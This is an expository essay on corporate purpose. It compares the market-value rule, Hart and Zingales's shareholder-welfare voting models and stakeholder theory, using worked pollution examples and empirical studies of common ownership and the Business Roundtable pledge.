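In reply, *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2022) identified a flaw in the second of these tests. If two airlines each carried half the passengers on a route and one of them left, the test still assigned the survivor half. The measure thus changed whenever an airline left a route, even if no shares had changed hands. Once this was corrected, changes in ownership predicted changes in fares more strongly than in the original study. The correction deals with the main objection, though how to treat bankrupt airlines is a separate question.

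An index fund owns a little of almost every company, including many that benefit when airlines expand. In a later paper, *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar and Vives (2025) found that fares rose with ownership links among airlines but fell with links between airlines and other industries. For the three largest fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the overall effect was to lower fares.

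Evidence from other industries is mixed. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Common Ownership Study Overview* (2025) reports no statistically significant link between common ownership and higher prices in any of 52 industries. The full report, *Common Ownership and Prices* (2025), acknowledges that some of the committee's members come from finance and some of its money comes from corporations. Backus and his co-authors found that breakfast cereal prices were more consistent with companies maximizing their own profits than with companies fully serving their owners' portfolios, though they couldn't rule out something in between.

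Common ownership may have more effect on whether companies enter a market. Melissa Newham, Jo Seldeslachts and Albert Banal-Estañol studied 395 drug markets in which patents expired or generic makers entered between 2004 and 2014. The American Economic Association's summary, *Shareholder overlap and drug market competition* (2026), reports that a generic maker was about 15 percent less likely to enter when its common ownership with the brand-name firm rose by one standard deviation.

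One way a fund that owns thousands of companies might influence the price of a plane ticket is by leaving managers alone. In research that Ederer and Tecu review, chief executives of companies with high common ownership had about 10 percent less of their wealth tied to their company's performance than those at companies with low common ownership. A manager with less to gain from winning customers may compete less hard without any shareholder asking her to.

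*A Tale of Two Networks*, by Ederer and Pellegrino, estimates the loss from common ownership if companies served their shareholders' portfolios. Under several assumptions about the influence of large investors, the loss in 2021 was between 3.5 and 13.2 percent of the combined gains of producers and consumers. Estimates for the whole economy cannot settle whether companies actually serve those portfolios. In *Common ownership in the U.S. economy*, an Equitable Growth summary of an earlier version, Ederer and Pellegrino note that their model cannot detect which objective firms maximize.

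The main argument for the market-value rule is that all the owners would approve of it. Common ownership undermines this argument, whatever managers do in practice, because owners who hold the whole market may all want an airline to give up some of its own value for the sake of their other shares. A diversified shareholder of Meta, the owner of Facebook, has sued on similar grounds. A defender of the rule can answer that society gains from competition between companies. This may be a good reason for the rule, but it rests on the benefit to customers rather than on what shareholders want.

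### Doing good with one's own money

Friedman had another argument for people who accept that shareholders care about more than money. When an executive spends shareholders' money on a social cause, he wrote, the shareholders "could separately spend their own money" on it if they wished. The company should therefore earn as much as it can and pay out the profit. Shareholders who care about rivers can then donate to protect them, and the others can keep their share.

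This reasoning depends on the premise that shareholders can do at least as much good with the money as the company could by giving up some profit. Economists call a social aim separable when this holds. Charity is the clearest case, and Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman about it. If a company gives 50 to a hospital, the hospital is no better off than if the shareholders had received the 50 and passed it on. Gifts can also be any size, so a shareholder who receives 5 can do a tenth as much good as the company could with 50.

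Friedman himself noticed an exception. Tax law may let a company give away money it would otherwise have paid in corporate tax, so shareholders can sometimes get more to their favourite charity if the company makes the gift. The premise is thus a claim about costs, and whether it is true can depend on the activity.

The choice between the two processes depends on the price of a clean-up. The dirty process gives shareholders 150 and the clean one gives them 100. If they could undo all the pollution for 40, they should choose the dirty process and pay for the clean-up, which would leave them with 110 and the river unharmed. If the clean-up cost 80, they would be left with 70, and anyone who wanted a clean river would do better to have the company not pollute it. Hart and Zingales think that much of the harm companies do is inseparable in this way.

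### What the owners' agreement shows

Even where all the conditions hold, the unanimity result concerns only shareholders. Zierhut and Hara stress that it is not a standard of social welfare, because the manager in their model considers only shareholders' interests. When a company has market power, its owners may all favour a plan that benefits them at the expense of outsiders.

The result also does not give the company an aim of its own. In the example, one owner wants to spend money now and the other wants to spend it next year. They agree on raising the company's value only because that gets each of them more of what they want. Anyone who knew their tastes, their shares and the interest rate could work out what they would tell the manager to do. If she follows that instruction, the company has an objective assigned by its owners, who could change it tomorrow. The theorem would still be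 true if she turned the project down, though both owners would then have a good reason to replace her.

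## The view that a firm should serve all that its shareholders care about

Hart and Zingales accept Friedman's view that managers should do what shareholders want, but not his guess that shareholders mostly want money. Some people buy electric cars to reduce pollution, or pay extra for fair-trade coffee that is no better than the ordinary kind. These people care about more than money, and many of them own shares. In 2017 Hart and Zingales asked why somebody who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution would not want a company she partly owns to do the same.

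Hart and Zingales concluded that a company should maximize shareholder welfare instead of market value. A company with a single owner can already do this. If she tells the directors to use a cleaner but less profitable process, nobody thinks they must refuse. Hart and Zingales see no reason for the directors' duty to change when there are several owners, although many owners are harder to consult and may want different things.

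### Harm that shareholders cannot undo

In 2022 Hart and Zingales gave examples of harm that is inseparable from production, where Friedman's advice to let shareholders do good with their own money fails. The chemical company DuPont produces a lot of plastic waste, which its shareholders could clean up only at great cost. The retailer Costco uses antibiotics in raising chickens, which is profitable but helps bacteria become resistant to the drugs. It is unclear how a shareholder could use a larger dividend to offset that resistance.

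Shareholders could pool their money and pay DuPont to cut its waste, but each would rather let the others pay, so they would probably never raise the money. If DuPont cuts the waste itself, every shareholder automatically bears part of the cost.

Hart and Zingales would let shareholders steer a company away from profit only where it can achieve a social goal better than individuals can. A company usually has this advantage because of its technology, but it can also come from market power or political influence. The maker of a scarce vaccine can make it widely available by lowering the price, which its shareholders could not easily do on their own. In 2015 Angie's List, an Indianapolis company, cancelled a $40 million expansion in protest against a state law that opponents said was aimed at LGBT people, and the state amended the law. Political influence is the riskiest of the three, since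 a company that can sway a legislature can do so for any cause that most of its shareholders favour.

Hart and Zingales still think it reasonable to keep purely charitable gifts off the shareholder ballot, though the question is less clear-cut than they first thought. People give too little to charity because someone deciding whether to feed a starving child ignores the satisfaction that others would get from knowing the child was fed. A shareholder vote that made every owner contribute could bring giving closer to the right level. But a founder could do at least as well by selling a company that is barred from giving to charity, for which investors would pay more, and putting some of the extra money into a foundation.

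### The voting rule of 2017

In the running example, the dirty process earns 150 and does 60 of damage to outsiders, while the clean one earns 100 and does none. The 2017 model gives each shareholder a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1, which is the weight she puts on total surplus. She puts the remaining weight, 1 − λ, on profit. If she owns a fraction α of the shares, she values the two processes as follows:

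- Dirty: (1 − λ) × 150α + λ × (150 − 60)α = (150 − 60λ)α
- Clean: (1 − λ) × 100α + λ × 100α = 100α

She votes for the clean process if 100 is more than 150 − 60λ, that is, if λ exceeds 50/60, or 5/6. In general, λ must exceed the difference in profit divided by the damage. The size of her shareholding cancels out, so shareholders with the same λ would vote the same way whether they owned ten shares or ten million. The clean process wins if the median vote belongs to someone whose λ is above 5/6.

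The rule also leads to Friedman's answer about charity. If a company gives away 50 and the gift does 50 of good, the threshold is 50/50, or 1, and no shareholder's λ can exceed 1.

The shareholders in this model care about damage only if they feel responsible for the decision that causes it, and only while they are deciding. Hart and Zingales compare them to a person who picks up litter she dropped but walks past other people's. Such a shareholder will pay full price for shares in a tobacco company whose policies she had no part in choosing, but she may vote against a profitable policy if she is asked to vote on it.

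Competition can encourage good behaviour in this model, although people often say it does the opposite. Suppose the company can make 100 units and sells them at 10 each. A unit costs 8.50 to make with the dirty process and 9 with the clean one, so profits are 150 and 100, as before. If competitors push the price down to 8.80, the dirty process earns only 30 and the clean one loses money, so shareholders who reject the dirty process will close the company and earn nothing. They now give up only 30 to prevent 60 of damage, and the threshold falls from 5/6 to 1/2. But closing the company may achieve little if a dirty rival takes over its customers and pollutes in its place. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that somebody else would do anyway.

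### Why the number of shareholders matters

By 2022 Hart and Zingales had changed the model so that a shareholder compares her own loss with the effect on everybody else, including her fellow shareholders. Suppose the company has n shareholders with equal stakes. If it switches to the clean process, each loses 50/n. Outsiders gain 60 and the other shareholders lose 50 − 50/n, so everybody else gains 10 + 50/n in total. She votes for the clean process if λ exceeds (50/n)/(10 + 50/n).

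| Equal shareholders | Own loss | Net gain to everybody else | λ needed to vote clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 10.05 | 0.005 |

Under the 2017 rule, the last column would read 0.83 in every row. The models differ because the earlier one multiplied the social effect by the voter's shareholding, so someone with a hundredth of the shares felt responsible for only a hundredth of the damage, or 0.6. Hart and Zingales made this assumption so that concern for society would not overwhelm concern for profit among small shareholders. In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) called it "ad hoc" and dropped it, along with the condition that people care only about harm they feel responsible for. Their main result is that concern for society then does overwhelm concern for profit among small shareholders.

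The later rule makes the theory much more hopeful. Under the 2017 rule, this company becomes clean only if most of its shares belong to people who care about outsiders almost as much as about themselves. A little concern is enough under the later rule if the shares are widely spread. As with the ski lodge, the company's conduct could then change without anyone's values changing. A sole owner with a λ of 0.5 would choose the dirty process, but if she sold the company to a hundred people exactly like her, they would vote for the clean one.

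Broccardo and colleagues apply this to DuPont's 1984 decision to release the toxic chemical PFOA into the Ohio River instead of burning it. Incineration would have cost $19 million, and the pollution did $350 million of damage. The Bronfman family owned about a fifth of DuPont, so incineration would have cost them $3.8 million, and they would have favoured it only if their λ was above about 0.01. It would have cost an investor with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market 19 cents. The calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the family had any part in the decision. A large shareholder is a problem here because doing the right thing costs her more, though economists usually welcome large shareholders because they have a reason to watch the managers.

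Neither assumption about responsibility is obviously correct. Someone with one share in an oil company may well feel that she is hardly responsible for its pollution. But a citizen voting on a law doesn't usually divide its benefits by the size of the population when deciding whether they matter. The 2022 result also depends on voters counting the cost to their fellow shareholders. Suppose the dirty process did only 40 of damage, so that switching would cost more than it was worth. A shareholder with a hundredth of the company who ignored the others' losses would still vote to switch if her λ was above 0.0125, because she would weigh 40 of damage against only 0.5 of her own money.

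### Amoral drift

Even if most shareholders would vote for the clean process, they may sell the company to somebody who will use the dirty one. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". Suppose investors expect the company to stay clean, so its shares are worth 100 in total. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy any shares at a price that values the company at 120. He adds that if he gets more than half, he will force the remaining shareholders to sell at a price that values it at 110. He plans to switch to the dirty process afterwards and earn 150.

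A shareholder with a hundredth of the company faces these possibilities:

| | The bid succeeds | The bid fails |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the offer | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| She refuses | 1.10 | 1.00 |

She does better by accepting, whether or not the bid succeeds. If it fails, she can buy her shares back for 1.00 and keep the difference. Her decision is very unlikely to determine whether the bid succeeds, so she feels almost no responsibility for the pollution that follows. Everyone else reasons the same way, and the bidder makes a profit of 30.

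The same person would vote against the dirty process, even though a single vote is also very unlikely to decide anything, because a vote for the clean process costs her money only if it decides the outcome. Refusing the offer costs her money every time, even when it changes nothing.

A rich environmentalist cannot easily do the reverse. If investors expect the company to use the dirty process, she would have to pay at least 150 for it, and it would be worth only 100 once she made it clean. In the 2017 model she never bids, because she doesn't feel responsible for the pollution before she owns the company and gets no lasting satisfaction from ending it. In the 2022 model she may bid, but only if she values the 60 of prevented damage at more than the 50 she loses, which again requires a λ above 5/6. She would also prefer some other environmentalist to pay. A hundred small shareholders could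 make the same change by voting if most of them had a λ above 0.05.

The drift would be weaker if people followed Kant and acted only in ways they could want everyone to act. A shareholder who reasoned like this would refuse the offer of 120 if her λ was above 1/3, since she would compare a gain of 20 with 60λ. But Hart and Zingales point out that such people would also never shirk at work or sell an overpriced car, so assuming that people behave this way would mean revising most of economics.

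American law has made these bids much harder. Court decisions in Delaware now largely prevent a bidder from paying the last sellers much less than the first, which removes the penalty for holding out. Many boards can also use a poison pill, which makes a takeover ruinously expensive unless the board withdraws it. In practice the bidder must then win a shareholder vote, and shareholders who prefer the clean process can vote against the bidder. Activist investors, who buy a small stake and campaign for change, also depend on other shareholders' votes. Hart and Zingales think some drift remains because many directors and fund managers mistakenly believe they have a duty to maximize market value.

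Hart and Zingales's model implies that companies with publicly traded shares will care less about outsiders than private ones do. In research they cite, Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found that private companies do more to curb pollution. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that takeovers are the reason.

### Selling shares or voting them

Many people who object to what a company does sell its shares, and some universities and churches do so as a policy. Broccardo and colleagues compared this with keeping the shares and voting. In their model, many companies face the same choice between clean and dirty production, and some investors announce that they will own shares only in clean companies. This lowers the price of dirty companies' shares, and managers who want a high share price may respond by cleaning up.

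When some investors sell their shares in dirty companies, the price falls and less scrupulous investors buy most of those shares. Suppose the clean process costs each company 50, as in the running example, and a fifth of investors refuse to hold dirty shares. In the model's main case, the value of a dirty company then falls by only a fifth of 50, or 10. Since divesting achieves so little and means giving up the more profitable shares, only very concerned people will do it. With 60 of damage per company, nobody divests unless some investors have a λ of at least 0.625, and some companies stay dirty if anybody's λ is below that. But a vote among investors with tiny holdings makes every company clean as long as most of them have a λ above zero.

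Divestment can also push companies to clean up when doing so costs more than the damage it prevents. If the damage were 45 and the cost 50, shareholders who counted both would vote to keep the company dirty, but a group of very concerned investors might still divest and cause some companies to switch. Divestors also have a reason to cheat, because once a company has become clean, they can sell their shares in it and buy shares in a dirty company that cost the same and earn more.

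Divestment may do better than voting if most investors are completely selfish, because voting then achieves nothing, while divestment by the others may achieve a little. The model also leaves out publicity. Newspapers may report each famous institution that joins a divestment campaign, while a shareholder vote makes news twice at most. A campaign may also change what people care about.

The evidence mostly supports the pessimism about divestment. Broccardo and colleagues cite research by Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, who found that divestment from South Africa under apartheid had no effect on the share prices of South African companies. Consumer boycotts have a better record. One review judged 24 of 90 at least partly successful. Other researchers have found that companies reduced their toxic emissions after environmental activists filed shareholder proposals. That is encouraging, but these were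 campaigns by determined investors, not the binding votes in the model.

### Who decides, and how often

Friedman objected to executives spending other people's money on their own causes. Hart and Zingales reply that in a vote the shareholders choose the cause themselves, as Chicago Booth Review's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* (2017) explains. This answers much of the objection, but managers still supply most of the facts. If a manager who disliked the clean process convinced shareholders that it would cost 65 instead of 50, even those who cared about outsiders as much as themselves would vote against it. Broccardo and colleagues admit that companies often know more about such trade-offs than investors do. Most American shareholder resolutions are also advisory, so managers can ignore the result. Hart and Zingales prefer binding votes but would accept a trial period without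 them.

A more practical worry is that shareholders would face too many votes. Hart and Zingales report that the large companies in the S&P 500 index received 2,410 social and environmental proposals between 2010 and 2019, and kept 19 percent of them off the ballot. The average company therefore held a vote on one every two or three years. This is a light burden for each company, but someone who owned all 500 through an index fund would have had nearly 200 proposals a year to study.

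In 2017 Hart and Zingales thought companies and funds could poll their investors online, which would be cheap and fast. In 2022 they suggested instead that investors could choose among ready-made sets of voting guidelines, such as one for Catholics or one focused on climate. They also imagined a "light green" fund that would support any proposal to cut carbon dioxide emissions at a cost of up to $100 a ton, and a "dark green" one with a limit of $200.

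Large fund managers have since let their investors choose among voting guidelines, but few investors have done so. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) reports that only 2 percent of eligible small investors joined Vanguard's pilot programme. Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026), in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, now argue that such programmes are bound to fail. Most investors, they say, will sensibly not bother to choose, which leaves the votes with the fund manager. If investors did choose, power would pass to the few advisory firms that write the guidelines.

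BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held about 22 percent of the shares in the typical S&P 500 company in 2025, up from 7 percent in 2000, which gives them a lot of voting power. Hart and colleagues propose that each fund draw a random assembly of its own investors, rather like a jury, to decide how the fund should vote on environmental, social and political questions. Members of a small group have a reason to study a question that millions of people would ignore. The proposal is promising, but it means not asking every shareholder, and the people who agree to serve may not resemble those who decline.

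### Shareholders who disagree

Suppose a majority votes for the clean process. The shareholders who wanted the dirty one lose money, which Friedman compared to a tax. Hart and Zingales reply that no outcome is neutral, because keeping the dirty process would equally impose a tax on the shareholders who object to it. This reply is hard to reconcile with their own models, in which a shareholder's concern for outsiders affects how she votes but not how well off she is afterwards. A concerned shareholder who loses the vote ends up with more money and is no worse off in any other way. She has suffered a loss only if welfare means getting what one would choose, so that must be what Hart and Zingales mean by welfare. If they meant how well off shareholders end up, the dirty process would be the better choice in their models.

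A majority vote can also fail to maximize shareholder welfare in this sense. Suppose the company has three equal shareholders, so that by the 2022 rule each votes for the clean process if λ is above 5/8. Two have a λ of 0.7 and the third has a λ of zero, so the clean process wins by two votes to one. After paying their share of the cost, the winners each value the change at about 2, while the loser is almost 17 poorer. The winners would not be willing to pay enough to compensate the loser. Hart and Zingales recognize that votes don't measure how much people care, and defend voting as a reasonable second best. The losers may also go to court, as eBay did when it was a minority shareholder in Craigslist.

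So far everybody has agreed that the dirty process does 60 of damage. Hart and Zingales also consider Danco Laboratories, the American distributor of an abortion pill. Danco is privately held, but they imagine that some of its shareholders oppose abortion and want the company to sell fewer pills, even if that lowers its profit. Those shareholders think wide distribution does great harm, while others think it does great good. An estimate of the damage could not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about whether wide distribution does any damage at all.

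The 2022 model looks less attractive in such a case. When shareholdings are tiny, money hardly affects anyone's vote. That is reassuring if voters agree about what is harmful and differ only in how much they care, but if they disagree, 51 percent of them can impose their moral views on the rest at almost no cost to themselves. Hart and Zingales concede that maximizing market value might be the best workable aim when shareholders' social views differ enough, but they want to see evidence for this first.

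Other critics object that some questions should never go to a vote. Hart and Zingales suggested that directors could ask investors whether they would give up some profit to avoid selling tobacco to children. Mejia (2021) replies that shareholders may not sell tobacco to children themselves, so they cannot authorize a manager to do it for them. Mejia concludes that managers should serve only shareholders' ethically permissible wishes, and that obeying the law is not enough because the law allows much that is wrong, such as profiting from algorithms that spread inflammatory lies. On questions that divide reasonable people, such as abortion, Mejia agrees that managers should defer to shareholders. *Maximizing shareholder welfare* (Mejia and Bonaldi, 2025) extends this into a wider criticism of the theory's assumptions.

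The point about tobacco is hard to deny. But somebody must decide which wishes are permissible, and Mejia leaves this to the board, with advice from ethics committees that include outsiders. This gives directors back some of the discretion that the vote was supposed to take away. They regain only a little if they confine themselves to ruling out clear wrongs, and much more otherwise.

The people who live with the pollution have no vote. Their 60 of damage affects the firm's decision only as far as shareholders give it weight, and if most shareholders have a λ of zero, it has no effect. Goo (2026), in *Is Shareholder Profit Maximization Efficient?*, argues that pressure from investors cannot solve this problem, because boards would still answer to shareholders and so have a reason to push costs onto others. Goo would give workers and other affected groups seats on the board, whereas Hart and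 Zingales would leave the board answerable to shareholders and rely on the shareholders' consciences.

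## The view that a firm exists for everyone with a stake in it

Stakeholder theorists think a company should directly serve its workers, customers, suppliers, lenders and the people who live with its pollution, instead of relying on shareholders to care about them. Merrick Dodd defended a version of this view in 1932. The management scholar R. Edward Freeman gave the view its modern form in his 1984 book *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach*.

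Freeman defined a stakeholder as anyone who can affect, or is affected by, an organization's pursuit of its purpose. This definition is wide enough to include a rival company and even a saboteur. That makes sense in a book of advice for managers, who need to watch anybody who could upset their plans, but few people think a company owes a saboteur anything. The definition also assumes that the organization already has a purpose, so a manager cannot use it to decide what that purpose should be.

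In 1995 Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston separated three claims that writers on stakeholders had often run together. The descriptive claim is that managers in practice treat a company as a meeting place of many interests. The instrumental claim is that companies do better on measures such as profit or growth when they look after their stakeholders. The normative claim is that stakeholders' interests matter for their own sake. Donaldson and Preston regarded the normative claim as the core of the theory.

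These claims need different kinds of support. *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation* (Magill, Quinzii and Rochet, 2015) cites a survey that asked chief executives whom a company should be run for. In Japan 97 percent chose all stakeholders, as did 84 percent in Germany, while 76 percent in the United States and 70 percent in Britain put shareholders first. The survey recorded what executives thought they should do, which is weak evidence for the descriptive claim. The instrumental claim, if true, gives even a manager who cares only about market value a reason to treat workers well. Only the normative claim could justify choosing the clean process when it permanently costs shareholders 50.

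### Investments that contracts cannot protect

The usual argument for giving shareholders control is that contracts protect everybody else. Stakeholder theorists reply that workers and suppliers also take risks that no contract can protect them against. Suppose a technician could learn a company's unusual software in her evenings. She values the time and effort this would take at 30, and it would raise the company's revenue by 50. Her managers promise her a raise worth 40, which would leave her and the shareholders each 10 better off.

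No other employer uses the software, so her new skill will be worth nothing elsewhere. Once she has learned it, managers who serve only the shareholders can withhold the raise, and she will probably stay. The shareholders then gain 50 and she loses 30. If she sees this coming, she won't learn the software, and both sides miss out on their 10. A written contract would help only if a court could tell how well she had learned the software. A supplier who makes moulds that fit one carmaker's doors faces the same problem.

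Shareholders' investments are at risk too. If a company buys machines that only its own technicians can run, the technicians can threaten to leave unless they get most of the profit. So the argument shows that whoever has control will be tempted to take the return on other people's investments, not that workers should have control instead.

The law professors Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout built their team production theory on this problem in 1999. Like Alchian and Demsetz, they began with joint work, where an equal split of the proceeds gives each member a reason to slack. If the members wait to divide the proceeds, they will waste effort fighting over them. Blair and Stout argued that the members, including the shareholders, are better off handing control to a board outside the team. They called directors "mediating hierarchs", whose job is to divide the proceeds so that everyone keeps contributing.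 Such a board would give the technician her raise, because other employees would stop learning new skills if it didn't.

Blair and Stout thought American company law already worked roughly like this, since shareholders cannot give directors orders. But shareholders elect the directors, and the technician has no vote. A board independent enough to resist the shareholders may also be able to neglect everyone with a stake in the firm.

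### A stakeholder objective written out

Magill, Quinzii and Rochet wanted to give managers something more definite than an instruction to be fair. They begin with a desert town that has one seller of fresh food, which sometimes spoils in the heat. Suppose customers pay 60 a day for food that is worth 100 to them. The grocer has already paid for the stock, so on a good day he earns 60 and his customers gain 40. When the food spoils, nobody gets anything. Better refrigeration would cost 8 a day and reduce the share of bad days from 20 percent to 10 percent. It would raise the grocer's average earnings by only 6 a day, so he won't buy it if he wants the most profit. But the town would be better off with it, because the combined gains of the grocer and his customers would rise by 10 a day, which is more than the refrigeration costs.

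The full model adds workers. A company can spend money to raise the probability π of a good outcome, such as a production line that works properly. Its manager maximizes

[π × (CSg + WSg + Rg) + (1 − π) × (CSb + WSb + Rb)] ÷ (1 + r) − γ(π)

The letters g and b mark the good and bad outcomes. CS is consumer surplus, or what the product is worth to customers beyond the price they pay. WS is worker surplus, or what workers earn beyond the least they would accept for the work. R is profit before the cost of the investment, r is the interest rate, and γ(π) is the cost of reaching the probability π. A manager who served only shareholders would use the same formula without CS and WS.

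Magill and colleagues prove that if there is only one such company, maximizing this total leads to efficient levels of investment and employment, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. The company also stops charging monopoly prices, because the extra profit would come out of its customers' surplus and the higher prices would lose sales that were worth making. The result fails when several companies compete, because each spends too much on avoiding bad outcomes and ignores the people at rival firms who would benefit from its failure. Giving customers and workers less weight than shareholders then improves the outcome, so equal weights are not always best even in this model.

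The manager also needs to know how large these surpluses are. Magill and colleagues suggest that companies issue tradable rights to work for them or buy from them. If the right to a job at a factory sells for 5,000, the job must be worth about that much more to a worker than the alternatives. The manager could then maximize the combined value of the shares and the rights. This works well if workers are alike. If some value the job at 2,000 and others at 20,000, the price will be close to 2,000, and a decision that matters greatly to the second group may barely change the price.

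A government could subsidize safer production instead, but Magill and colleagues doubt that officials could tell extra maintenance or quality control from ordinary expenses. Workers and customers are closer to the company and know more. For widespread harm, Magill and colleagues prefer taxes and regulation, and they leave its victims out of the company's objective. A company with that objective would choose the dirty process if the damage fell on people far from the factory and the choice made no difference to customers or workers. The careful economic version of stakeholder theory can therefore lead to the same choice as maximizing market value.

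### Who sets the weights

Jensen complained that stakeholder theorists refuse to explain how managers should trade one group's interests against another's. Almost any decision helps somebody, so a manager who cuts dividends can point to higher wages, and one who cuts wages can point to lower prices. Without an agreed way to judge managers' performance, nobody can hold them accountable, and Jensen thought this helped explain why so many of them liked the theory.

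Stakeholder theory can meet Jensen's demand for a single-valued objective by using a weighted sum, such as profit minus some weight times the damage. The choice between the two processes then depends on the weight.

| Weight on damage | Dirty process | Clean process | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 − 60 = 90 | 100 | Clean |
| 0.5 | 150 − 30 = 120 | 100 | Dirty |

The dirty process scores higher only if the neighbours' weight is below 5/6. Suppose a manager whose bonus depends on profit picks it and says she gave the neighbours a weight of 0.5. She can claim that she balanced everyone's interests, and nobody can prove otherwise. If the company's charter had fixed the weight at 1, anyone with the figures could see that she had chosen a score of 90 when 100 was available. Jensen's objection is a good one against letting managers choose their own weights, but it doesn't rule out weights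 that somebody else sets in advance.

Somebody must also decide whose interests count. If the dirty process employed extra workers who would be 20 worse off in total without those jobs, it would score 110 with equal weights and be chosen. The result also depends on the figures managers report. A manager who reported the damage as 45 instead of 60 could raise the dirty process's score to 105, even with a weight of 1 and no extra workers. Market value has an advantage here, because the investors who set a share price lose their own money if they get it wrong.

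Explicit weights can at least be tested against what a company does. Del Prato and Fleurbaey (2026), in *Workers as Partners*, model a company that maximizes profit plus a weight η (eta) times its workers' surplus. Suppose a job pays 100 and is worth 20 more to the worker than being unemployed. With η at 0.5, the company decides how many jobs to offer as if the wage were 90, so it hires more people than a profit-maximizing company would. It also pays more, especially where workers have few other offers and seldom leave. An economist could look for this pattern in wage data. But the model takes η as given and doesn't explain who would choose it.

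Founders could write the weights for each group's interests into a charter, or a legislature could set them. In Germany, employees' representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory boards of the largest companies, and the weights come from bargaining among members who answer to different groups, not from a formula.

### Enlightened value maximization

Jensen wanted managers to pay attention to stakeholders. A company that cheats its suppliers will soon be left with bad ones, and Jensen doubted that employees would ever feel much enthusiasm for raising a share price. Under Jensen's proposal, "enlightened value maximization," managers study every group's interests, as stakeholder theorists recommend, but settle conflicts by choosing whatever adds most to the firm's long-run value. Jensen counted lenders' claims as well as shares in that value, which rules out gambles that enrich shareholders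 by less than lenders lose.

A manager who followed this rule would choose the clean process only if the pollution would eventually cost the company more than 50, perhaps through lost customers. The law scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, find no real difference between this kind of position and ordinary shareholder value. That seems right as far as shareholders and outsiders are concerned, though the reminder to look further ahead may improve some managers' decisions.

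*Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”* (2004), by Freeman and two co-authors, defends stakeholder theory in reply to Anant Sundaram and Andrew Inkpen, who had argued for shareholder value on grounds similar to Jensen's. The paper rejects the contrast between shareholders and stakeholders, since shareholders are stakeholders too. It argues that managers create value by finding arrangements that customers, suppliers, workers and investors all want to join, and that a manager who starts by asking whom to sacrifice will miss many of these arrangements.

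This is sensible advice, because an engineer who keeps looking may find a third process that earns 155 and pollutes nothing, and then the manager doesn't need any weights. If the engineer doesn't find one, the manager must still choose between 50 for the shareholders and 60 for the neighbours, and Freeman's reply gives no method for choosing.

### What executives did with their freedom

Stakeholder theorists have mostly trusted directors and executives to balance stakeholders' interests. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement in which 181 of them promised to "deliver value to all" their stakeholders. In 1997 the association had described serving shareholders as directors' paramount duty. Many journalists treated the new statement as a turning point, but Luigi Zingales called it "a marketing ploy with no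 real bite", as Fortune (2021) reported.

In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) tested whether the promise changed anything. They collected more than 600 documents covering the two years after the statement from the 128 American public companies whose chief executives had signed it. Boards publish governance guidelines that usually explain whose interests directors should serve. In that time, 105 of the companies updated their guidelines, but only nine changed the wording about purpose, and 57 kept wording that committed directors to shareholders and mentioned no other group. Apple's board updated its guidelines on the statement's first anniversary and kept a sentence about shareholders' long-term interests.

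Shareholders at 26 of the companies proposed steps to put the statement into practice. All 26 opposed the proposals, and most replied that signing had not required any changes. The companies commonly paid directors partly in shares, but Bebchuk and Tallarita found none that tied directors' pay to how well workers or other stakeholders did. In their earlier article, they reported that most chief executives had signed without asking their boards.

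This is strong evidence that the signatories didn't think they had promised to change, but weaker evidence about how they treated people, because the documents don't record wages, injuries or emissions. A company could have raised wages without changing its guidelines. Some executives may also have believed they were already serving all their stakeholders. The Roundtable's president, Joshua Bolten, wrote a year after the statement that companies had kept their commitments.

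Many American states have constituency statutes, which let directors consider workers, customers and communities when they sell a company. A second study, *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2020), examined what directors did with this right in 105 sales to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019, in 18 states with such laws. Private equity firms buy companies to raise their financial returns, which can put jobs at risk.

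The directors and executives negotiated a price for shareholders well above the previous share price, and often extra payments or a promise of continued employment for executives. But in 95 percent of the sales, they negotiated no limit on the buyer's freedom to fire workers, and in the rest, the workers had no power to enforce the limit. In 2021, Bebchuk and colleagues revised the sample to 110 sales in 17 states and again found that directors generally didn't bargain for stakeholders.

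They find other explanations unconvincing, such as doubt about what the laws allowed and the need for shareholders to approve the sale. They blame incentives instead, because a buyer who must keep unwanted workers will pay less, which costs the shareholders money and may also cost the executives negotiating the sale.

A sale may be an unusually hard test, because directors who are about to leave have little reason to worry about the staff's goodwill, whereas in an ordinary year they need people to keep working. But legislators passed these laws largely with takeovers in mind. Bebchuk and colleagues also examined sales to other kinds of buyer, where workers are probably at less risk, and again found little protection.

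The economist Colin Mayer objected that Bebchuk and Tallarita had asked which arrangement would be most profitable instead of which would be best for society. They answered that they, too, were asking what would be best for society. They want companies to treat stakeholders better, but through labour laws, consumer protection and carbon taxes. In their view, relying on executives' goodwill would make it harder for shareholders to discipline executives and would weaken the demand for such laws.

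Defenders can answer better by pointing to how companies choose and pay their directors. Shareholders elected the directors in both studies, and many directors held shares. The studies show that a promise or a legal permission achieves little while directors have those incentives. Neither study tested what would happen if workers chose some of the directors, or if managers' pay depended on the value of Magill and colleagues' worker rights, though Bebchuk and Tallarita expect such reforms to be difficult and costly.

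### An aim or a duty to balance

If a company followed Magill and colleagues' formula, its objective would be set by law, custom or its founders. The objective would not be the company's own, because every term in the formula comes from what customers, workers and shareholders gain.

Without weights, stakeholder theory specifies whose interests directors must consider, much as a judge must hear both sides. It doesn't rank the dirty process against the clean one, so directors can carry out this duty and still disagree about which to choose. The duty therefore falls short of an objective for the company. Jensen and Meckling, who denied that a firm has any objective, could accept it because it binds the directors as individuals.

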